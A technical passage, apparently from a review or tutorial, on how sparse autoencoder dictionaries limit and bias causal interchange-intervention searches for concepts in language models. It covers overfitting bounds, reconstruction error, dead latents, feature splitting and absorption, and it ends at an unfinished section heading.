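The number of possible selections gives a rough idea of how easily a search could fit its training pairs by chance. For a dictionary of 16,384 latents, the number of ways to pick 10 is

$$\binom{16384}{10} \approx 2^{118},$$

so specifying one selection takes about 118 bits. A single DAS direction in Llama2-7B consists of 4,096 real numbers, all of which gradient descent can adjust.

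A standard result in learning theory, Hoeffding's inequality, shows why the smaller number helps. Suppose a researcher fixes a list of *M* possible selections in advance and scores them on *n* independent pairs. With probability at least 1 − δ, no selection's IIA on those pairs exceeds its true IIA by more than

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln M + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For 2<sup>118</sup> selections, 5,000 pairs and δ = 0.05, the margin is about 9 percentage points. If the search may pick 100 latents, there are about 2<sup>875</sup> selections and the margin rises to 25 points. The guarantee is weaker for real pairs, which often reuse the same cities and so are not independent. The formula does not apply to DAS, for which *M* is infinite, and the bounds that do apply generally grow with the number of dimensions. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) gives a related bound for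 a different task, detecting unsafe text without labelled examples. Under that bound, the amount of data required grows only with the logarithm of the dictionary's size.

The guarantee covers only overfitting, and not correlated concepts or unusual internal states.

A dictionary also restricts the search only if the search selects few latents. It usually has more directions than the activation space has dimensions, so a combination of enough latents can approximate almost any direction, including spurious ones. This is much harder with 10 latents, since by a rough calculation even the best 10 of 16,384 would capture no more than about 6% of the squared length of a random direction in 4,096 dimensions.

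Selections can be very large. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) applied learned masks to RAVEL's country attribute with three types of SAE, each with about 65,000 latents. The masks are meant to find the smallest sufficient set, but they selected 12,900, 2,828 and 3,654 latents, each more than the 2,304 dimensions of the activations in the model, Gemma-2-2B. Specifying which 12,900 latents were picked takes roughly 47,000 bits, so the restriction leaves a lot of room for overfitting. The real freedom is smaller, because only 7,715, 1,167 and 1,750 of the selected latents were active in at least eight contexts. Still, a set of a thousand or more latents does little to show where the model stores the country, and a random set of the same size might do as well.

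### Missing concepts and correlated substitutes

The restriction makes the search less flexible and adds statistical bias. The search is less likely to fit noise, but it can only return answers that the dictionary can express. This tradeoff is good if the dictionary contains the concept. Otherwise, the search either fails or returns the nearest substitute.

*A Benchmarked Diagnostic for Sparse Decomposability of Dense Causal Subspaces* uses a method called *causal sparse distillation*, which takes a subspace that DAS has already found and measures how much of its effect remains when the swap is restricted to a small set of latents from a fixed dictionary. At some sites in a 27-billion-parameter model, DAS worked but a few latents could not reproduce the effect. *Geometry, Not Scale Alone, Predicts Sparse Recovery of Causal Subspaces* reports that two properties of the dictionary predict how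 well a few latents reproduce the effect, with an R² of 0.89 on held-out cases. One is how closely the best latents' directions line up with the DAS subspace, and the other is roughly how many dimensions the dictionary's directions spread over. Model size had an R² of −2.00, which is worse than predicting the average for every case.

However, a low recovery is hard to interpret, because the dictionary may lack a concept that DAS located correctly, or DAS may have found a spurious subspace that the dictionary rightly excludes.

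Sparse dictionaries may be unable to represent some concepts. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a proposal that activations consist of a sparse sum of feature directions plus a dense component that no low-dimensional subspace contains. If so, a sparse dictionary would not cover the dense component, however well it was trained.

Even when the dictionary contains the right latent, the search may pick latents for correlated concepts, so how the researcher selects latents still matters. In synthetic tests with a known answer, the distillation method picked exactly the right latents despite correlated distractors. Learned masks failed the same test, and so did choosing latents by their difference in average activity.

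Correlation can also affect the dictionary itself. *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains that classical theorems guarantee recovery of the true directions, up to their order and scale, when activations are exactly sparse and the active features occur in sufficiently varied combinations. Language models violate this condition because their features occur together. Without further assumptions, no unsupervised reconstruction objective can separate two features that always occur together, as *From Approximation to Emergence* points out.

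According to *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026), training can stably recover two features even if they are highly correlated, provided that switching one off leaves the range of the other unchanged. Country and language may nearly meet this condition. German is an official language in Austria as well as Germany, so a "German" feature can be active without a "Germany" feature. An attribute that never varies separately from the country would be much harder to distinguish from it.

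### Features of the activations and features of the model

Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, raised a more fundamental objection in a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong. It argued that methods such as SAEs are likely to find "features of the activations", which describe the patterns in a layer's activations efficiently, when researchers want "features of the model", the units in which the model actually computes. The argument has these steps:

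1. An ordinary SAE learns from the activations of one layer, with no information about how later layers use them.
2. Activations contain structure that the model does not use.
3. The model's computation has structure that the activations of one layer do not reveal.
4. The most efficient description of the activations may therefore differ from the units that the model uses.

Structure that a network doesn't use can come from the data. Suppose a network receives two numbers that always lie on a complicated curve, but treats them as independent. The curve appears in the activations, and an SAE may devote latents to it. Unused structure can also be a by-product of computation. Apollo Research describes an MLP layer that approximates *x*² with ten neurons. The layer's output depends on only one direction in this ten-dimensional space, but nothing in the activations singles that direction out.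 When a commenter tried principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, on this example, the second component came fairly close to *x*² but did not help much in understanding the network. A researcher could find the right direction here by inspecting the output weights, but that would be much harder in a layer whose 40,000 neurons compute 80,000 such functions at once.

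A dictionary can miss the units a model uses. Apollo Research illustrates this with a model that represents blue and red squares and circles, and whose later layers read colour and shape separately. An SAE with four latents can have one for each colour and one for each shape, with two active at a time, or one for each combination, with one active at a time. The sparsity penalty favours the combinations, so the SAE learns "red square" rather than "red".

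Suppose the base is a blue square, the source is a red circle, and a restricted search has to swap only the colour. The result should be a red square, but the "red square" latent is inactive on both inputs, so no swap can turn it on. Swapping every latent gives a red circle, which has the right colour but the wrong shape. The rule that inactive latents contribute nothing, which protected the model earlier, now prevents the correct intervention, whereas DAS could find the colour direction.

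In the discussion below the post, Apollo Research agreed that SAEs do not always learn combinations. For example, if three colours and three shapes were active at once, there would be nine active combinations but only six separate features, so the sparsity penalty would favour the separate features. Apollo Research argues that the sparsest description need not be the one the model uses. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) also notes that SAE features are not the only way to decompose a model's activity.

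One commenter replied that researchers can test whether the model uses a feature by intervening on it. They can also repeat the analysis on random text or on a model with random weights, to see whether the method finds similar structure where the model has learned none. Interchange interventions already perform the first test, so a restricted search should reject latents that describe unused structure. However, the commenter noted that changing a feature the model has not learned may still change the output if it affects features the model has learned. Interventions can also only reject latents, not add a colour latent to a dictionary that has none, so this part of Apollo Research's argument stands.

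Another commenter argued that "red square" is useful even if the model works with red and square separately, because researchers can reconstruct the model's units from what happens in later layers. Apollo Research answered that the same defence works for plain neurons, since neurons represent the activations with no reconstruction error and every linear feature is some combination of them. The commenter replied that researchers can see which concepts are present from interpretable latents but not from neurons. This advantage helps people label what they find, but it does not show that the model computes with it.

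Hoang and colleagues found some empirical support for the objection. When they removed the same latent in many contexts, its effects on the output rarely lay along a single direction, even when the latent was interpretable. But a latent can have varying effects without being an artefact. One that helps the model copy words, for example, should have different effects depending on the word. There is also a precedent for finding the right units from data alone. In the 1990s, researchers decomposed natural images into sparse components and, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recounts, found a surprising match with cell activity in the primary visual cortex.

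Apollo Research agreed with a commenter's suggestion that the post contained no conclusive argument against decomposing layers separately. The objection shows that an SAE can miss the model's features, but not how often.

### Dictionaries trained on downstream effects

One response is to give the SAE information about later layers during training. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) did this with GPT-2 small. They replaced a layer's activations with the SAE's output, ran the rest of the model, and trained the SAE to preserve the model's predicted probabilities. This "end-to-end" training still needs no concept labels. In another version, they also trained the SAE to keep later layers' activations close to their original values.

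Each dictionary began with 46,080 latents for 768 dimensions. The table compares three that damage the model's predictions by similar amounts. A latent counts as in use if it was active at least once across 500,000 tokens.

| Training objective | Active latents per token | Latents in use | Increase in prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct the layer's activations | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
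| Preserve the output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Preserve the output and later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The ordinary SAE needed about twice as many active latents, which suggests that it uses much of its capacity to represent structure that has little effect on the output. This supports Apollo Research's second step.

But when the SAE was trained to preserve only the model's output, the activations in later layers moved much further from their original values, and training again from a different random start gave quite different latents. The SAE had apparently found a way to get the same predictions through different computations in the model, a risk that DAS shares. Adding the later activations to the objective largely fixed both problems, although the end-to-end versions took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train as the ordinary SAE.

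*Features that Make a Difference* (Olmo, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) helps decide which latents stay active by using gradients, which estimate how a small change in an activation would affect the output. At the same sparsity, its reconstructions preserved the model's performance better than those of ordinary SAEs. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trains one SAE on the input of an MLP layer and another on its output, with a penalty that encourages each input latent to affect only a few output latents. These methods all use information that an ordinary SAE lacks, but Apollo Research doubts that any existing method handles all of its counterexamples.

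Apollo Research preferred to decompose the model's weights instead. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced an early method, and Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues extended it to a small language model with 67 million parameters in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026). They split each weight matrix into simple parts that each read one direction and write another. During training, they favoured decompositions in which only a few parts matter on any input, and checked that the other parts were unnecessary by removing them in the combinations most likely to change the output. The parts showed less feature splitting than comparable dictionaries of activations. Because each part reads a particular direction, the method could in principle supply a causal search with candidate directions that already reflect how the model uses its activations.

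## Checking what the dictionary leaves out: reconstruction error and dead latents

SAEs reproduce activations only approximately, even when trained end to end, so a concept can lie partly outside the dictionary, in the reconstruction error. The dictionary may also contain a suitable direction whose latent never fires on the relevant inputs. Researchers can measure both problems before starting a search, but they first have to decide how to handle the error in a swap.

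### Two ways to swap latents

Let $h$ be the base activation, $z$ its latents, and $z'$ the same list with the selected latents set to their source values. The SAE splits the activation exactly into a reconstruction and an error term:

$$h = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}} + \varepsilon(h).$$

A replacement intervention is the latent swap described earlier. It discards the error term and passes the edited reconstruction to the rest of the model:

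$$h_{\text{new}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z' + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

An additive intervention keeps the original activation and adds only the decoded change:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h + W_{\text{dec}}(z' - z).$$

The two results differ by exactly $\varepsilon(h)$, the base's error term.

Under replacement, the later layers receive a damaged activation even if the researcher selects no latents. The model may then get a continent question wrong because the reconstruction lost information about the continent. This lowers the *Iso* score even though the swap did no harm, so swapping nothing can score below the usual 50% on RAVEL. A fair baseline is the model running on the unedited reconstruction.

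The additive version avoids this because selecting no latents leaves the model unchanged, and any change in the output comes from the selected latents. But the error term keeps its base value. If part of "France" lies in the error, it stays there when the latents switch to Japan and may bias the answer towards France. Even swapping every latent gives the model the source's reconstruction plus the base's error, a combination that may not occur on any real input. An additive swap can therefore understate how much the model relies on a concept. Scores from the two methods are not directly comparable, so a paper should state which one it used.

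Current studies use both. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), which concerns models that control robots, uses the plain reconstruction to check how well the SAE preserves behaviour and additive edits to test selected latents. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* uses only additive interventions. *PhysSAE* (2026), on networks that solve physics equations, gives the usual reason for additive edits, which is that they isolate one latent's contribution and so do not depend on how well the SAE reconstructs the layer. That is true of the edited term, but a slight error in the latent's direction can still distort the effect.

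### A tiny error that doubles the effect

A variant of the three-neuron network that is not in the original paper can illustrate this. Its output weights are (0, 100, 1) instead of (0, 2, 1). The hidden layer is still (*x*, 0, *x*), and the output is still *x* because the second neuron is zero on every input. Suppose an SAE learns the direction (1, 0.01, 1) instead of (1, 0, 1), with a latent that takes the value *x*. The reconstruction is then (*x*, 0.01*x*, *x*). Its squared error is 0.0001*x*², which is only 0.005% of the activation's squared size, 2*x*².

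With a base of 1 and a source of 5, the correct output after a swap is 5:

| Intervention | Hidden layer | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Reconstruction without a swap | (1, 0.01, 1) | 2 |
| Replacement swap | (5, 0.05, 5) | 10 |
| Additive swap | (5, 0.04, 5) | 9 |
| Swap of the error term alone | (1, −0.04, 1) | −3 |
| Swap of the whole vector | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |

The additive swap moves the output by 8 when the correct change is 4. The replacement swap also moves it by 8, from the reconstruction's output of 2 to 10. Normally the error term cancels the latent's excess effect, but neither swap updates the error along with the latent.

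A large reconstruction error can also leave the output unchanged. A dictionary with only the direction (0, 0, 1) reconstructs the hidden layer as (0, 0, *x*) and misses half of its squared size. Either kind of swap still gives the correct output of 5, because the missing neuron has an output weight of zero. Squared error counts all directions equally, but the later layers can be very sensitive to some directions and unaffected by others.

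Real dictionaries show the same mismatch. Chaudhary and Geiger found two GPT-2 dictionaries with similar squared errors at the same layer. One preserved 67% of the model's knowledge of which country a city is in, while the other preserved 1%.

### What the error term contains

In some SAEs, the error is a modest share of the activation but matters a great deal to the model. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, trained dictionaries for Pythia-70M whose errors made up 1–15% of the variance. They treated both latents and error terms as components and estimated each one's effect on the output. On subject–verb agreement, with pairs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", fewer than 100 components accounted for most of the model's performance. Removing the error terms in the residual stream severely disrupted the model, while removing those of the attention and MLP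 layers did less damage.

But the model also lost its ability to do the task when only a few important components were removed and every error term was left in place. The error terms were therefore necessary for the model to work normally, but they didn't contain enough information to do the task on their own.

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tested how well a linear map could predict the error from the activation, which would be impossible if the error were random noise. They used public dictionaries for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, fitting the map on 150,000 activations and testing it on another 97,000. It explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vector, depending on the dictionary. A similar regression explained 70–95% of the variance in the error's squared length. The predicted error pointed in a substantially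 different direction from the activation (cosine similarity of about 0.5), so the result can't be explained only by SAEs underestimating the size of activations.

Engels and colleagues take the predictable part as a sign that SAEs fail to learn some linear subspaces. The rest, which they call nonlinear error, seems to be different. They trained a separate SAE on each part of the error from a Gemma dictionary. The SAE for the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its latents were about 5 percentage points less interpretable. These differences are modest, but the nonlinear part also scaled differently. In the middle layers they examined, it stayed about the same size as dictionaries grew by orders of magnitude at a fixed L0, and a better encoder hardly reduced it.

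Both parts of the error affect the model's predictions. When Engels and colleagues added either one back to the reconstruction, the prediction loss fell roughly in proportion to that part's size. A restricted search at these sites therefore misses information the model uses, and a larger dictionary would probably recover only some of it. DAS can still reach all of it because it works on the original activation.

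Sparse dictionaries may handle components that are active on almost every token badly. SAEs often contain dense latents, which fire on more than 10% of tokens, and researchers had suspected that these were artefacts of training. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested this at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*. They removed the subspace spanned by the dense latents from the activations and trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE learned far fewer dense latents, but removing the subspace of an equal number of ordinary latents did not have this effect. The dense latents must therefore reflect something in the model's activations. Some of them track a token's position in its sentence, which is relevant almost everywhere.

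Dense latents also tend to come in pairs that point in opposite directions, because a latent cannot go below zero and the SAE needs two to cover both directions along a line. Suppose one latent of a pair is 3 on the base and the other is 2 on the source. Swapping both moves the activation from +3 to −2 along the line. Swapping only the first moves it to 0, and swapping only the second moves it to +1. A search that picks one latent of the pair therefore makes only part of the change, and the direction may appear to matter little.

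Engels and colleagues had suggested giving SAEs a separate channel for dense structure. In *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not*, Deng, Jin and colleagues built one by adding a small 24-dimensional linear component alongside the SAE at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. This reduced the number of dense latents by up to 84%. Removing the component from the activations multiplied the model's prediction loss by 7.5, while removing the 24 directions of greatest variance, which are almost the same geometrically, multiplied it by 2.8.

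Their comparison of the dense component with sparse latents is the most relevant to restricted searches. Removing the dense component multiplied the loss by 7.5, while removing the 787 latents most closely aligned with it multiplied the loss by only 2.9. Accuracy at classifying exam questions by topic fell from 98.7% to chance without the dense component, but barely changed when they removed 2,048 latents related to topic. A search that selects a few latents would probably fail to change the topic, since the information is spread over so many of them. The loss figures do not tie the dense component to any one concept, because removing it damages almost everything the model does. The topic result is more specific, and it suggests that researchers should include the dense component as an additional candidate in the search.

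### Dead latents

A dead latent never activates on any input. In practice, researchers test for this on a finite sample, such as the 10 million tokens used in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025). Once a latent is inactive on all the training data, its encoder receives no gradient, so training cannot move it to a more useful direction.

Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, trace many of these deaths to the SAE's starting point. Before training, when the offsets are zero, a latent with encoder direction $w_i$ receives the score

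$$w_i \cdot h = w_i \cdot \mu + w_i \cdot (h - \mu),$$

where $\mu$ is the average activation. The first term is the same for every input and the second varies. Suppose one neuron is always near 1,000 while the others vary around zero by about 1. An encoder weight of +0.01 on that neuron adds 10 to the score, and the latent fires on everything. A weight of −0.01 subtracts 10, and it never fires.

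In a top-k SAE, a latent with a positive score can also die if others always outrank it. With 8,192 latents and *k* = 64, an extreme average activation would cause the same 64 latents to be selected on every input, leaving 99.2% of the dictionary dead. Simon and colleagues measure how extreme the average activation is by dividing its length by the typical variation around it. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, this ratio had a rank correlation of 0.82 with initial deaths from negative scores and 0.89 with deaths from being outranked.

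Subtracting the average activation before training removes this cause. In AlphaFold3, a model of protein structure, this cut the share of latents that were dead at the start from 98% to under 5%. Other remedies try to revive dead latents during training. Resampling periodically resets them towards directions that the SAE reconstructs badly, and auxiliary losses train them to reconstruct the remaining error. Auxiliary losses help latents that are outscored by others, but Simon and colleagues found that they do little for latents whose scores are always negative.

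Dead latents are less of a problem in language models, and Simon and colleagues trained dictionaries without any for every language model they tried. But they used only one middle layer per model, and dead latents can be harder to avoid at other sites. Wang and colleagues found that attention outputs vary mainly within a subspace whose effective dimension is about 60% of that of the full space, compared with about 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. Latents that start outside this subspace tend to die. In a dictionary of a million latents for attention outputs in Llama-3.1-8B, 87% were dead. Wang and colleagues reduced this to below 1% by starting the latents inside the subspace and using an optimiser suited to sparse gradients.

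Dead latents mostly cause misses in a causal search. Selecting one has no effect on a swap, so it cannot produce a false positive. But if 70% of 32,000 latents are dead, the remaining 9,600 have to represent everything, and some may merge concepts that a fuller dictionary would separate. A merged latent could then change the answer because it also carries a correlated concept.

### Latents that point the right way but stay silent

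A latent's decoder direction can match a concept almost perfectly even if the latent fires only when the concept is absent. This can happen because the latent's encoder and decoder directions may differ.

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, a July 2026 audit, demonstrated this in a small network that compressed 32 features into 8 dimensions and represented 22 of them well. The audit trained two top-k SAEs with 128 latents each, a good one with *k* = 4 and a deliberately degraded one with *k* = 13. For each of the 22 features, it found the latent with the closest decoder direction, presented the feature alone on 500 inputs, and removed the latent to see what changed. The inert shares mentioned earlier were 17 of the 22 matched latents in the degraded SAE (77%) and 2 of 22 in the good one (9%). None of these inert latents ever fired for its feature.

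Poor geometric matches account for most of the 77%. The abstract describes these features as having passed the usual standard for a match, a cosine similarity of at least 0.90, but the main text shows that only one of the 17 did. The other 16 were paired with the nearest latents available. In the audit's repeat of the work with a fully deterministic training procedure, 18 features in the degraded SAE passed the standard, and 3 of their latents (17%) were silent. The good SAE again had 2 silent latents out of 22. These lower figures better describe how often a close match is silent, though they still come from one training run per SAE.

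Both silent matches in the good SAE had cosine similarities above 0.999 and arose from the geometry of superposition. The network stored two features in opposite directions along one line. The SAE learned a single latent for the line, which fired for one feature and stayed at zero for the other. The matching procedure ignored signs, so it counted the latent for both. Better training would not help, because a more accurate direction matches both features even more closely. Forcing the latent's direction into the activation with the opposite sign strongly raised the silent feature's output. The direction could therefore write the feature, but an interchange intervention would miss it because the latent must detect the feature first.

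The audit also tested 83 concepts on a public dictionary for GPT-2 small. Only 7 had a match above a relaxed standard of 0.5. One of those 7 latents never fired, but 7 is far too few to estimate a rate. Latents in language models may be silent for other reasons, such as absorption by a more specific latent.

A latent can instead fire on some phrasings of a concept and not on others. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, measured how often a latent that was active on a text stayed active on a paraphrase. They trained top-k SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 with three dictionary sizes and three values of *k*, and three random starts for each combination. For rare latents, which fire between 0.5% and 5% of the time, the results were:

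| Active latents allowed (*k*) | Rare latents still active after a paraphrase |
|---|---|
| 32 | 64.5% |
| 64 | 59.1% |
| 128 | 49.7% |

Dictionary size made a difference of only about 2 points. Reconstruction improved as *k* rose, so a researcher who chose the dictionary with the lowest error would get the least stable rare latents. Of the latents with scores just above the cutoff, 94.1% dropped out after a paraphrase, compared with 0.6% of those farthest above it. One latent fell from 128th, the last rank allowed, to 155th when the wording changed.

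These figures may not apply directly to a causal search. The paraphrase test averaged activations over all the tokens in a text, whereas an interchange intervention usually works at one token. Changing *k* also changes which latents count as rare, so the rows do not cover the same set of latents. And some latents rightly respond to wording that a paraphrase removes. Still, a country latent that fires under one prompt template but not another would make a search fail on held-out templates, even if the model represents the country the same way in both.

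Huang, Jiang and colleagues propose an extra training loss that encourages the latents active on a text to stay ranked above their closest competitors when the text is paraphrased. The loss raised the stability of rare latents on new texts by 8.8 points with little change in reconstruction. The gain was only 1.7 points in a Qwen model, and stability fell by 0.8 points in Gemma-2-9B.

### Checks before the search

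The quickest check is to replace the activation with its unedited reconstruction, at the layer and token where the search will intervene, and measure the model's accuracy on the task's prompts. If the model can no longer name the country Paris is in, a replacement swap at that layer and token cannot give a meaningful result.

General tests of reconstruction are too lenient for this purpose. In *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) derive an upper bound on the original model's loss from its loss when running on reconstructions. The bound also includes the gap between the two losses and a penalty for new texts that need latents not seen in a calibration sample. In Llama-3-8B, later layers gave tighter bounds, partly because the remaining layers amplified the error less. The pattern was much weaker in GPT-2 small. But a dictionary passes if the bound is lower than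 the loss from guessing every token with equal probability, and it could pass even if its reconstructions no longer represented any country.

The error term needs its own test because an additive swap can hide the loss. Let $m(h)$ be the model's preference for the source's answer over the base's, such as a logit difference, when the base run continues from activation $h$. The share of the full effect that the error term carries is

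$$\frac{m\big(h_b + \varepsilon(h_s) - \varepsilon(h_b)\big) - m(h_b)}{m(h_s) - m(h_b)}.$$

Researchers should calculate the same share for a swap of all the latents, with the base's error left in place. In the altered toy network, where $m$ is the output, the latents account for 200% of the effect and the error term for −100%. In a real model the two need not add up to 100%, because later layers are not linear. Marks and colleagues noticed that error terms accounted for less of the total effect in their better SAEs, and suggested using this as a measure of quality. A large share for the error term, whether positive or negative, means that the dictionary does not isolate the concept at this site, so a failed search is weak evidence that the model does not represent it. If swapping all the latents reproduces nearly the whole effect, the failure is more likely due to how the search selects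 them.

Researchers can run the encoder once over the task inputs and record how often each latent fires at the chosen token. They can safely drop latents that never fire there. They should also count how often each latent's value differs between base and source, since a latent with the same value for every city contributes nothing to a swap. They should count separately for each prompt template, including those held out for testing, because a latent that fires on 90% of the training prompts may not fire on a new phrasing.

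## Checking how the dictionary divides a concept: splitting, absorption and unstable features

Latents can be active on the task's inputs, and reconstruct them well, without matching the target concept. The dictionary may spread one concept over several latents, merge it with another, or divide it differently from one training run to the next.

### Splitting

Feature splitting occurs when a dictionary divides one concept among several latents. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a simple case in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. They gave Gemma-2-2B words to spell and looked for latents that track a word's first letter. In one dictionary of about 16,000 latents, two latents tracked the letter L, one firing on tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and the other on tokens that start with a capital.

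To detect such splits, they trained a classifier on the single best latent for a letter, then on the best two, and so on. They scored each classifier by F1, which combines the share of its positive predictions that are correct with the share of true cases it identifies. If an extra latent raised the F1 by more than 0.03, they counted a split. Splits were more common in sparser dictionaries.

A search that selects both L latents loses nothing. But if its training pairs contain only lowercase words, the lowercase latent alone gives a perfect score. A researcher may then label that latent "starts with L", although swapping in its value from "Lima" would transfer nothing. The label is too broad, but the finding is not spurious, because the model does use this direction.

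Splitting can also make a search miss a concept. For example, a dictionary might divide each country among ten latents, each covering a tenth of the contexts. A successful swap then has to turn off the latent active on the base input and turn on the one active on the source input. If the two contexts vary independently, a selection with one latent per country works on only about 1 pair in 100. A search that tests latents one at a time or in small groups would probably discard all of them.

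### Absorption

In feature absorption, a general latent does not activate in cases that a more specific latent covers. The sparsity penalty encourages this because it increases with total activity. Suppose the features "starts with S" and "short" have perpendicular directions of length one. Two separate latents represent the word "short" with a total activity of 2. A single latent that combines both directions reconstructs the word just as well with an activity of only 1.41.

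Chanin and colleagues reproduced absorption in an SAE with four latents, using four known features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. They then allowed the second feature to occur only together with the first. The first latent stopped firing whenever the second feature was present, and the second latent learned to reconstruct both features. Chanin and colleagues also proved that absorption lowers the training loss in this setting.

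In Gemma-2-2B, one latent detects words starting with S with an F1 of 0.81. It fires on most such words but not on "short", where a latent for that particular word fires instead. The "short" latent has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 to the direction of a linear probe for S, about a fifth of the main latent's similarity. But it is about five times as active, so it adds a similar amount of "starts with S" to the residual stream. Removing it hurt the model's spelling of "short" far more than removing any other latent did. Removing it had no significant effect once the probe's direction had been deleted from it.

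An interchange intervention fails here in both directions. With "dog" as the base and "short" as the source, the "starts with S" latent is zero on both inputs, so swapping it transfers nothing. With "short" as the base and "dog" as the source, swapping the latents for D and S adds a D, but the "short" latent still writes an S. Swapping the "short" latent as well would correct the letter, but it would also change which word the model represents.

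Countries and continents form the same kind of hierarchy, because every city in France is also in Europe. If a "France" latent has absorbed "Europe", replacing it with a "Japan" latent changes the continent too. The search then scores poorly on RAVEL's *Iso* prompts, even if the model represents country and continent separately.

To measure how common absorption is, Chanin and colleagues looked at words that a probe classified correctly but that activated none of the letter's own latents. They counted a case as absorption if one other latent had by far the largest effect on the spelling and its direction was at least slightly similar to the probe's. The absorption rate is the number of these cases divided by the number of words the probe classified correctly. It rose with dictionary size and sparsity. Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones and their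 own SAEs for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B.

The measure probably underestimates absorption, because it does not count cases where several latents share the absorbed feature or where the main latent fires weakly. It also works only up to layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B's 26 layers, because after that attention has already copied the letter to another token. Using a less sparse dictionary does not fully solve the problem. Letter latents in sparse dictionaries missed many cases, but those in less sparse dictionaries fired in many cases where they should not have, and no SAE matched the linear probe.

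### Latents compared with a supervised dictionary

Researchers can see what the latents miss because first letters are easy to label. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) extended this approach to indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. They described each prompt by the recipient's name, the repeated name and the order of the names. For each value, such as "the recipient is Mary", they averaged the activations of all prompts with that value and subtracted the overall average. The resulting supervised dictionary uses only three directions per activation. More than 80% of the time, replacing one direction with another gave the same answer as swapping in the activation from a prompt with the corresponding change.

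They then tried to make the same edits with SAE latents. For each prompt, a step-by-step procedure chose which latents to remove and add to bring the activation as close as possible to its target. With SAEs trained on the task's own prompts, changing up to six latents could reverse the name order and, to a small extent, replace the recipient. SAEs trained on general web text often needed changes to 32 or more latents, and did about as well as task-trained SAEs with random directions.

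Makelov and colleagues did not tune their SAEs exhaustively. Their procedure also chose latents by minimising distance instead of testing the effect on the output, so a causal search might choose better ones. But their procedure could pick different latents for each prompt, while a restricted search usually has to pick one set for all prompts, which is harder.

They also described two ways in which the SAEs divided the task badly, both at one of the name mover heads. The first is occlusion, in which a stronger concept keeps the SAE from learning a weaker one. The head uses both the recipient's name and the repeated name, and removing either changes the logit difference by about 0.5. Yet across a wide range of training settings, the SAEs learned clear latents for many recipients but very few repeated names. The directions for recipients were only slightly longer than those for repeated names.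 The more Makelov and colleagues shrank the recipient directions in the activations before retraining, the more latents the SAEs learned for repeated names. A search for the repeated name in the original dictionary would probably fail, although the head contains the variable and depends on it.

The second is over-splitting. Name order has only two values, but the SAEs divided it among ten or more latents, each active on a small set of prompts with no evident common meaning. SAEs trained with different random starts or different data learned more similar latents than chance would predict, so chance alone doesn't explain the splitting. In a simplified model with two clusters of activations, Makelov and colleagues showed that an SAE with many random latents can reach a lower loss than one with a single latent per cluster, even with unlimited data, so more training data would not necessarily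 help.

### Why a larger dictionary does not settle the matter

If a small dictionary lacks a concept, researchers can train a larger one. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether dictionaries approach a single correct list of features as they grow. They compared eight SAEs for the same layer of GPT-2 small, ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents, and two for Gemma 2 2B.

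The first experiment inserted latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improved, the latent carried information that the smaller SAE lacked, and if it got worse, the latent duplicated something the smaller SAE already represented. Latents without a close match in the smaller dictionary tended to improve the reconstruction, which shows that small dictionaries do omit concepts. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no counterpart among the 768 of the smallest. One of these fired on the phrase "make sure", and the smallest SAE's reconstruction was considerably worse where that phrase occurred.

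But large dictionaries also combine concepts. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, with 2,304 latents, on the decoder directions of an SAE with 49,152 latents. The second SAE used about four of its latents to describe each direction. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for science, fame, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time. The parts also resembled the latents of a small SAE trained directly on GPT-2's activations. However, the parts explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so many large-dictionary latents may contain something that these parts do not capture.

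A search in a small dictionary may therefore miss a concept, while a search in a large one may find it only in fragments or mixed with other concepts. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and choosing one that suits the task. If the researcher chooses the size by IIA, that choice also depends on labels and needs its own held-out test.

### Concepts with more than one dimension

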